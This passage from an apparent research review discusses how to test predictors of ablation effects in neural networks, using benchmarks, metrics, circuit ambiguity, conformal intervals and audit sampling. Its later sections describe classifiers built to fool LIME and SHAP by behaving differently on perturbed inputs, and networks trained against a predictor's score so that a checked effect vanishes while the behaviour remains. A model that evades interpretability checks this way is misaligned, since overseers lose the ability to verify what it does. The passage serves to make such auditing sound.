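| Components | Ablates components that every fitted mask kept | Leaving some components unmeasured |
| Behaviours | Holds out a whole task with all its variants | Making a shortlist for a new task before measuring anything |
| Target networks | Holds out a whole network with all its tasks | Using the predictor on a network nobody has ablated |

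Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a predictor will pass the next. For example, COAR's correlations of about 0.7 on new masks don't show how well it would do on a new image, because each formula covers only one image.

New random masks also differ from the masks people want predictions for. An engineer will usually delete the set with the lowest predicted loss, and picking the lowest of many predictions favours sets whose loss the predictor underestimates. Suppose that the true loss from deleting any one of 1,000 candidate sets is 5 points, and that the prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted loss will then be about 1.8, but the true loss for that set will still be 5. The test should therefore include some sets chosen this way.

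It is hard to make sure that held-out behaviours and networks are really new. Khadka's twelve training behaviours were variants of three tasks, so holding out one variant would have been an easy test. His seven transfer behaviours were a harder test. Tan, Maynard and colleagues faced the same problem in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) with InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to carry out known programs. The correct circuit for each network is therefore also known. They trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected edges, to predict from activations and gradients which edges belong to the circuit.

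The researchers started with 84 pairs of network and task, but 48 of these had the same circuit as one of eight others. A random split would have put copies in both the training and test sets, so they removed the duplicates and kept related pairs in the same set. After adding eight pairs they made themselves, they had 25 for training and 16 for testing.

On the 16 unseen pairs, the median area under the ROC curve was 0.946. A version that couldn't pass information between edges reached 0.926, so most of the performance came from the features of individual edges. The predictor passes at the hardest level, but only for tiny networks with artificial circuits. The largest network had 1,520 edges, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 small. The labels also recorded circuit membership, not the size of an ablation effect.

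Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, trained a mapping from importance scores for the components of a small Llama 3 model to scores for a larger one. They then selected components by these scores and measured how faithful the resulting circuits were, averaging over many circuit sizes. On tasks left out of training, mapping from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one gave an average of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for gradient scores computed directly on the larger model and 0.25 for an untrained mapping. For an 8-billion-parameter target, the best mapping reached only about half the direct method's score on multiple-choice questions. Training the mapping requires patching the larger model, so the experiment tests it on new behaviours but not on a new target network.

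### Simple baselines

A predictor can score well by learning something obvious, so the tester should also score predictions that require little or no training:

- The mean effect is the same prediction for every mask. R² already measures improvement over it.
- The number of ablated parts often explains much of the loss, as it does in pruning.
- Layer position can be enough when the same few layers matter on every input. A rule based on the kind of token and the layers came close to the explainers of Li and colleagues at predicting whether a patch would change Llama's reply.
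- A gradient estimate needs no ablation runs, so a predictor that can't beat it has wasted its training runs.

For joint ablations, the sum of the measured separate effects is a further baseline, and it beat Tomaszewski's trained predictor on most pairs.

Counting the parts kept is a surprisingly strong baseline in the three-part network, whose output is 4·(A or B) + C. The average output is 0 with no parts kept, 3 with one, 4.67 with two and 5 with all three. Predicting these averages from the count alone explains 74% of the variance over the eight masks, while the best linear formula, which has a coefficient for each part, explains only 69%. Testing on masks of equal size, as Shah and colleagues did with COAR, removes this baseline's advantage.

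It also helps to know the best score a predictor could reach. If the ablation draws replacement values at random, or the tester averages over only a few prompts, two measurements of the same effect will differ. Suppose two independent sets of measurements, equally noisy, have a correlation of 0.81. Even a perfect predictor of the true effects would then have a correlation of only 0.9 with either set.

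### What each measure of agreement misses

The next table gives the measured effects of ablating six heads, three sets of predictions, and how each set scores.

| | Measured | Every effect doubled | Top two swapped | Small effects reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | −5 | −10 | −4 | −5 |
| Head 2 | −4 | −8 | −5 | −4 |
| Head 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Head 4 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
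| Head 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Mean error | | 2.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Correct signs | | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Most important head found | | Yes | No | Yes |

Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and measurements follow a straight line with any positive slope. A predictor that doubles every effect therefore gets a perfect correlation, even though its mean error is the same as if it had predicted zero for every head. This does no harm if the predictions are only used to make a shortlist. But an engineer who can accept a loss of up to 5 points would keep head 2 because its predicted loss is 8, even though deleting it would lower the score by only 4.

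The predictor that swaps the top two heads has a correlation of 0.97 and the smallest mean error of the three, but it ranks the wrong head first. The correlation would be even higher if the list included hundreds of heads whose ablation has almost no effect.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the predicted and measured effects. It gives every component equal weight, so in a large network it mostly measures the order of thousands of components that hardly matter. Mean error is in the units of the output measure, so it suits someone who needs to predict a loss. But an average over thousands of tiny effects can hide a large error on an important component. Sign agreement ignores size, and for effects near zero the measured sign is often noise.

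Recall of the top k is the share of the k largest measured effects that are also among the k largest predictions. It ignores order within the top k and everything outside it, and it is unstable when several effects near the cut-off are almost equal. Such near-ties partly explain the low recall of heads on GSM8K.

The tester can also ablate the k components with the largest predicted effects and record the damage. This measures what the user cares about, but it doesn't check the predicted values and can't show whether another set would have done more damage.

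The correlation also depends on whether the tester pools results across images. Suppose one image has a margin near 10 under every mask and another has a margin near 0. A predictor that always outputs each image's average margin would have a correlation close to 1 on the pooled results, even though it can't distinguish between masks on the same image. Shah and colleagues avoided this by computing a correlation for each image and averaging the correlations.

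### Testing the chosen components together

Researchers often use predictions to pick a set of components and then present that set as the circuit for a behaviour. This claim is about the whole set, so the set needs its own test.

Ablating the components a predictor selects is informative only with a control, because removing any large group of components does damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a random set of the same size as a control, with the same mix of heads and MLPs. Across five models and six tasks, ablating circuits made of heads and MLPs usually did more damage than ablating this control. But ablating the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The difference in accuracy was 0.7 points for circuits chosen by integrated gradients and 5.4 points for those chosen by relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal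 that divides credit among components layer by layer. Another task's circuit is therefore a stricter control than a random set.

The tester can also keep only the chosen components and measure the circuit's faithfulness, as most benchmarks do.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers compare methods for finding circuits on the same data. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the John and Mary sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard school science questions.

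Most of the methods score every edge. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, patches the rest with activations from a matched prompt, and computes

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_patched) / (m_full − m_patched),

where m is the logit difference and m_patched is its value with every edge patched. It repeats this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2 raises the CPR but counts as badly in the CMD as one with a faithfulness of 0. The benchmark's leaderboard uses private test prompts, which for the John and Mary task contain names absent from the public data.

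*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight new methods. The table gives CMD scores, and its last two rows are competition entries.

| How edges are scored | GPT-2 small, John and Mary | Qwen, John and Mary | Qwen, colours | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
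| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Only edges with a stable sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

The exact patching results matter most for ablation predictors because a perfect predictor of single-edge effects would reproduce them. On Qwen, exact patching scores far worse than rough gradient estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of patching edges separately may not predict the effect of patching many together. They did not test how much each reason contributes.

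The stable-sign method recomputes the scores on resampled data and drops edges that help in some samples and hurt in others. It did well on most tasks, but it did worse than plain attribution patching on Llama's colour questions, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09. Averaging four methods gave the highest CPR for GPT-2 small, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. A CPR this far above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, so they are poor copies of it.

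*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later tested RelP on Llama-3.1. Compared with the benchmark's original methods, RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two. Several methods score 0.03 or less on the John and Mary sentences, so the harder questions now distinguish methods better.

These scores all depend on the type of ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with higher faithfulness was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts.

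Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping edges in and out of known ones. On the year-completion task, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and in 53.4% under zero ablation. In those zero-ablation cases, the higher-scoring circuit was 25.5 points worse on average. Part of this gap is disagreement between the two types of ablation, because Geng and colleagues always used resample ablation to measure behaviour on new prompts.

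### Whether circuits reproduce the model's errors

A circuit can have high average faithfulness and still behave differently from the model on prompts the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by scoring circuits separately on the model's correct answers and on its errors. On an error, a circuit gets credit only for giving the same wrong answer as the model.

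GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 John and Mary prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers found by hand and three circuits found automatically. Under mean ablation, these circuits agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right but on only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, so missing most of them barely changes an average over all prompts.

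Models tend to make errors by small margins, so any disturbance could flip them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally small margins. This matching made little difference on the John and Mary task, where the hand-found circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. It mattered more on the benchmark's science questions. For Llama on the hard questions, with 2% of the edges kept, matching lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. One circuit for Python documentation also reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers, so not every circuit does worse on errors.

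They then searched for components to restore to the hand-found circuit. Adding 63 attention-head outputs, each at a particular token position, raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%. Random additions of the same kind raised it to between 17% and 41%. With the 63 outputs added, agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points.

Some of the restored heads carry information about the sentence's object, which is irrelevant to the task but influences the model's choice of name. When the researchers replaced what these heads read from a word such as "bone" with what they read from "snack", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of 137 recovered errors. An ablation predictor trained on average effects over mostly correct prompts would rate such heads as unimportant, so a tester should check its accuracy on the model's errors separately.

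### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes these tests may be only one of many that would pass. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small. They trained a mask over the model's edges to keep as few edges as possible while preserving the right answers, with all other edges set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit.

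On the John and Mary task, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, and both got every sentence right. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. Twenty searches on the John and Mary task gave circuits with an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

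The researchers found that three of those 11 edges form a path from the input through the first MLP and head L10H7 to the output. With everything else removed, these three edges give 86.7% accuracy. The researchers then deleted them from the intact model in every combination.

| Edges deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

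The losses from ablating the three edges separately add up to 0.4 points, but ablating them together causes a loss of 68.8 points. A predictor that was exact for single edges would therefore rank these three among the least important in the network. Even as a group, though, they aren't always needed. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three, they found no accurate circuit for the whole task, but they found accurate circuits for each of the two orders in which the names can appear.

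They also prove that, under certain assumptions, such alternatives must exist. If the contributions of edges roughly add up and the model chooses the right answer by a clear margin, any set of edges with about the right total will also give that answer. Many sets must have nearly the same total, because the number of possible sets grows so fast with the number of edges. For example, there are 155 million ways to choose 15 edges from 30.

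The number of circuits that qualify depends on how strict the test is. Chen and colleagues required only that the right name be more likely than the other name. With a different search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when trained for the right answer, and 34% when trained to match the model's full output distribution. Requiring circuits to reproduce the model's errors might rule out more circuits.

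Better predictions can't resolve this ambiguity. For the three-part network, an exact predictor gives an output of 5 when only A and C are kept, and also when only B and C are kept. Both pairs are complete circuits of the smallest possible size. The eight outputs are all that ablation can show about this network, and they give no reason to choose one pair over the other. A researcher who used these correct predictions to publish A and C as the important components would still be wrong to conclude that B doesn't matter.

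Narrower claims can still be correct, such as that a set is sufficient under a given ablation and output measure, or that removing it worsens that measure by a certain amount. A researcher can also say that a component belongs to every sufficient set found so far, which is true only of C in the three-part network. This claim is provisional because further searches may find a sufficient set without that component. The most direct check is to repeat the selection with a penalty on the components already chosen and see which ones are still selected.

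## Deciding how far to rely on a predictor

A predictor can agree well with exact measurements on average and still be wrong about the components someone acts on. This can happen because people act on the most extreme predictions, because a trained predictor has learned a shortcut, because the target network behaves differently when disturbed, or because someone has trained the target to get a good score from the predictor.

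### Selection favours errors

Picking the set with the lowest predicted loss favours sets whose loss the predictor underestimates. Picking the components with the largest predicted effects can also rank a component with no effect above one with a real effect. Suppose that 1,000 components have no effect and that the prediction errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest prediction among them will be about 0.32 on average, so an additional component with a true effect of 0.3 will rank first only about 40% of the time.

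The remedy is to measure the top-ranked components exactly and report the measurements instead of the predictions. Measurements averaged over a few prompts are noisy too, so a researcher who uses them to choose the final components should measure those components again on new prompts.

Selection also makes stated margins of error less reliable. Conformal intervals use the errors on past cases to give a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the predictions should have missed the true outcome 1% of the time, but missed it more than 30% of the time among the drugs that looked promising. Jin and Ren's remedy is to base the interval for a selected case only on past cases that the same rule would have selected in its place. For a shortlist of 20 heads, this means using only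 the errors on heads that would have made the shortlist.

### Shortcuts and encoded answers

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied explainers that select the important parts of an input. A selector network picks some pixels of an image, and a second network predicts the class from those pixels alone. If the two are trained together, the selector can learn to classify the image itself and encode the class in its choice of pixels. With one such method, L2X, the second network identified 96.0% of handwritten digits from a single pixel, while a network that saw the whole image identified 97.8%. One pixel can't show which digit an image contains, so the second network was getting the answer from the selector's choice of pixel.

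To detect this, Jethani and colleagues use a test they call EVAL-X, which feeds the selected pixels to a separate network trained on random selections, so that it has had no chance to learn the code. Accuracy for L2X fell to 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. When they trained a selector against such a network from the start, its selections gave 86.7% accuracy under EVAL-X.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) say that an explanation encodes the answer if knowing which inputs it selected helps to predict the answer, even after one knows the values of those inputs. For example, suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are random bits, and the answer matches *a* 90% of the time when *c* is 1 and matches *b* 90% of the time when *c* is 0. An explanation that shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0 lets a user predict the answer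 with 90% accuracy. But *a* alone matches the answer only 70% of the time, and the explanation never shows *c*, which determines whether *a* or *b* matters.

EVAL-X scores this explanation above one that always shows c. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode, but no explanation limited to one input can reach that score here. They developed another test, STRIPE-X, that ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

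An explanation that selects components can also encode the network's answer. Suppose one head always raises the logit for "cat", another always raises the logit for "dog", and other heads distinguish the two animals. An explainer with access to the network's answer can keep whichever of the first two heads raises that answer's logit and ablate everything else. The reduced network gives the same answer as the full one on every image, although neither of those heads helps to recognise the animal. Running the real network with these ablations doesn't reveal the problem, but keeping the same components for every image does, because a fixed selection can't carry information about the answer.

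Test data can also contain shortcuts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined a common way to test descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. A language model reads a description and some text with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the examples where the feature was active, its strongest activation was always on the middle token, the ninth of 17. A rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked scored higher than the language models.

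The study then used text without this regularity and had a model predict a feature's activations from its description. The predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when the descriptions were right and 0.013 when they were shuffled, so on this text the model was using the descriptions. A tester can apply the same control to an ablation predictor by shuffling the masks or activations among the test cases. Any accuracy that remains comes from something other than the shuffled input.

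### Targets that behave differently when disturbed

Sometimes the misleading behaviour is in the model being explained. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested two widely used tools that explain a decision by altering the input many times and fitting a linear formula to the results. They built classifiers that, on ordinary data, decided entirely by a sensitive attribute such as race, but followed a harmless rule on inputs that looked artificially altered. Standard versions of both tools failed to flag the sensitive attribute. The deception worked because the altered inputs were easy to distinguish from real ones.

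Later defences use the same difference. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare the target's answers on altered inputs with its answers on the most similar ordinary inputs. In their tests, this comparison detected the deceptive classifiers and exposed the hidden features. Other defences they review keep the altered inputs closer to real data. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack.

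These experiments altered inputs, but ablation also puts a network into a state that rarely or never occurs in normal use. Exact measurement wouldn't solve the problem, because a predictor that matched the measurements perfectly would reproduce the misleading behaviour. It is safer to use replacement activations the component really produces, and to check whether the conclusions hold under several types of ablation. Disagreement between types is a reason not to rely on any single one, but it doesn't prove deception, since self-repair and spoofing can also cause it.

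### Training a network against the score

An engineer might try to remove an unwanted behaviour by training the network to reduce the predicted effect of the component that produces it, but this may lower the prediction without removing the behaviour.

In the three-part network with output 4·(A or B) + C, ablating C lowers the output by 1. Suppose that training penalises this effect and the network develops a duplicate of C, called D, so that the output becomes 4·(A or B) + (C or D). Ablating C now changes nothing, so the penalty falls to zero, although the intact network behaves exactly as before. This could happen even with a perfectly accurate predictor, because the penalty covers only single ablations. If the predictor is inaccurate, training can also reduce the penalty by moving the activations to a region where the predictor underestimates the effect of ablation.

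The closest evidence comes from optimising explanations rather than networks. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) made explanations of film reviews that encoded the answer and scored them with EVAL-X. With only ten words or word fragments selected from each review, accuracy reached 83.7%, within the ten-point margin that the researchers counted as escaping detection. EVAL-X missed these deliberate codes, although it had detected codes that arose by accident in training.

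An engineer who trains a network against a predictor should therefore judge the result by measurements not used in the training, including joint ablations. The predictor also needs refitting, because training has changed the network it was fitted to. Using the predictor to choose the best of many trained networks carries a milder version of the same risk.

### Estimating which predictions are unreliable

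A predictor would be safer to use if it came with a warning about its worst predictions. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) tested two such warnings for explainers, which are networks trained to output Shapley values of input features. The first is based on how much the outputs differ among 20 copies of the explainer, each trained from a different random starting point. The second uses an additional network trained to predict the explainer's error.

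Both picked out inputs with poor explanations. The table compares the average squared error on all inputs with the error on the half that looked most reliable.

| Task | All inputs | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 0.014 | Below 0.003 |
| Predicting how often people share a news article | 0.032 | Below 0.025 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.11 | Below 0.07 |
| Detecting toxic text | 0.032 | Below 0.007 |

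For the remaining inputs, they run the target on some altered inputs to get a new estimate, then take a weighted average of this and the explainer's output. They choose the weights using separate calibration data. On the news and toxicity tasks, the new estimates were less accurate than the explainer, so replacing the explainer's output with them increased the error, while the weighted average reduced it.

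Neither warning detects every kind of error. If all 20 copies learn from labels with the same bias, they will all give the same wrong answer. For example, copies trained on attribution-patching estimates could all rate a head with saturated attention as unimportant. The additional network learns from the gap between the explainer's output and a noisy label, so it may flag inputs where the label is unreliable and the explainer is right.

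### Conformal intervals and shifted inputs

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a guarantee. Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, applied it to models that predict Shapley values of input features. For an ablation predictor, a 90% interval would work as follows:

1. Measure 99 effects that played no part in fitting the predictor.
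2. Compute the absolute error of each prediction and sort the errors.
3. Take the 90th smallest error, for example 0.2.
4. Report each new prediction with a margin of 0.2 on either side.

The interval contains the true effect at least 90% of the time, provided that the new cases come from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. This holds even for a poor predictor, but its intervals will be wide. The guarantee covers each effect separately, so with 90% intervals for 144 heads, about 14 intervals could miss the true effect on a typical input. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib and Boström, 2024) instead bounds how similar a set of approximate scores is to the true set, which lets a user reject the whole set at once.

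Intervals can also be narrower for easy cases if the method estimates how difficult each case is, but this takes time. On 30 datasets, the versions that estimated difficulty by comparing each case with its nearest neighbours were slower than computing the Shapley values with TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees.

The guarantee fails when the inputs change. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested this by predicting the noise made by aerofoils, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time on data like the calibration data, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of test cases. Giving more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that had become more common raised the figure to 90.8%. This correction used the exact weights, which a user would normally have to estimate.

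Weighting also reduces the amount of usable data. With weights w, n calibration cases are worth roughly

(Σw)² / Σw²

equally weighted ones. If 90 of 100 cases have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 10, the whole set is worth only about 12.

*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the conditions for this correction. The mix of inputs may change, but the relation between input and outcome must stay the same, and every kind of input in the new data must also be possible in the calibration data. These conditions might hold when the new data has a larger share of long prompts. They probably won't hold after someone fine-tunes the target, because the same component can then have a different effect on the same prompt, so that case needs new exact measurements.

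The standard guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studies coverage for the one set a user has. With a suitably stricter level, the intervals reach the intended coverage with high probability over the draw of that set.

### Auditing a ranking of 1,024 heads

A small audit can check a ranking without assuming anything about how the predictor works. Suppose a predictor ranks the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Before measuring anything, the researcher sets a threshold for a large effect. They then measure the exact effect of ablating each of the top 20 heads and each of 100 heads drawn at random from the other 1,004.

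Measuring the top 20 heads shows which predicted effects are real, and measuring the random sample shows how many large effects the predictor may have missed. If a fraction p of the remaining heads have large effects, the chance that none of them appears in the sample is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. So if none of the 100 sampled heads has a large effect, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the remaining heads, or some 30, have large effects that the predictor missed.

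An exact calculation, which accounts for the fact that no head is drawn twice, lowers the limit slightly to 28. The table gives the limit for other sample sizes when the sample contains no large effect.

| Heads measured at random | Large effects that may remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 56 |
| 100 | 28 |
| 240 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 |
| 954 | 0 |

After 100 measurements with no large effect, the limit of 28 is the most large-effect heads that could remain undetected, not an estimate of how many do. If one of the 100 heads had a large effect, the limit would rise to about 45. Showing that no large effect remains takes almost as many measurements as testing every head.

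A network has more components when they are defined more finely, so the same percentage of them is a larger number. If a sample of 100 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small contained no large effects, the rest could still include up to about 940.

The audit covers only the ablation, output measure and prompts that the researcher used, and only single heads. A and B in the three-part network would both pass it. The 1,004 lower-ranked heads form 503,506 pairs, and even if a sample of 100 pairs included none with a large joint effect, almost 15,000 pairs might still have one. Patching random subsets, as Kramár and colleagues do for AtP*, covers more heads per run but relies on the effects roughly adding up.

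### Must the predictor itself be interpretable?

Some ablation predictors, such as Goodfire's importance network, are as hard to understand as the networks they describe. Researchers disagree about whether this defeats the purpose of using them.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts machine-learning researchers who work on prediction with interpretability researchers, who "are in the explanation business". On this view, interpretability researchers need to know both what a network will do and which structures inside it produce that result. A list of accurate ablation effects doesn't identify those structures, and an opaque predictor adds another network that needs explaining.

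An interpretable predictor also has a practical advantage, because users can anticipate some failures that they would have to discover by experiment with an opaque one. For example, anyone who reads a linear formula can see that it has no term for redundancy, and so can expect it to fail on A and B.

The alternative is to require only that people can check the predictor. The explainers of Li and colleagues meet this requirement because real interventions can test their answers. *Interpretability as Compression* notes that explanations only a machine can understand are useful for some purposes. An engineer who wants a shortlist of heads doesn't need to understand how the predictor made it, because exact measurement will show which heads belong on it.

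The weakness of this position is that a check measures accuracy only on the kind of case it tested. Li and colleagues also scored their explainers' descriptions of sparse autoencoder features by how well they predicted where each feature was active. Llama-3.1-8B, explaining itself, scored 45.1 out of 100 on new features but 32.0 on the differences between two prompts' activations, which were not in the training data. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 40.6 to 12.3. The scores on new features did not indicate how large either drop would be.

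For screening and editing, a predictor that people can check is enough, because they can get the exact result before relying on the prediction. Interpretability matters more where nobody can run the relevant test, such as measuring every joint ablation of a large network. But an interpretable predictor can still be wrong, so it needs the same measurements as an opaque one. The formula 1 + 2A + 2B + C, for example, is easy to read but wrong on all eight masks.

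### How much checking each use needs

The amount of checking should depend on what happens if the predictor is wrong. In screening, an overestimate leads to one extra measurement, while an underestimate may leave an important component undetected. In editing, engineers use the predictor only to choose a change, and they can test the changed network. Safety claims are often claims of absence, for instance that no other part of the network can produce a dangerous behaviour. A random sample can't establish this, because it can miss a rare combination that makes the claim false. A deliberate search for damaging masks also gives stronger evidence here than random masks do, and such a search broke Goodfire's decomposition when random masks did not.

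| Use | Checks before relying on the predictor |
|---|---|
| Screening: choosing which components to study | Measure the whole shortlist exactly on new prompts. Measure a random sample of the other components and report how many large effects may remain. |
| Editing: deleting or changing components | Run the edited network itself. Include rare tasks and behaviours that should not change. Repeat the tests after any retraining, and compare the result with a random edit of the same size. |
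| Safety claims: stating that a network does or doesn't depend on something | Measure joint ablations exactly, under several types of ablation. Search for combinations that break the claim, preferably with people who did not build the predictor. Confirm that nobody trained the network against the predictor's score. Limit the claim to the inputs and interventions tested. |
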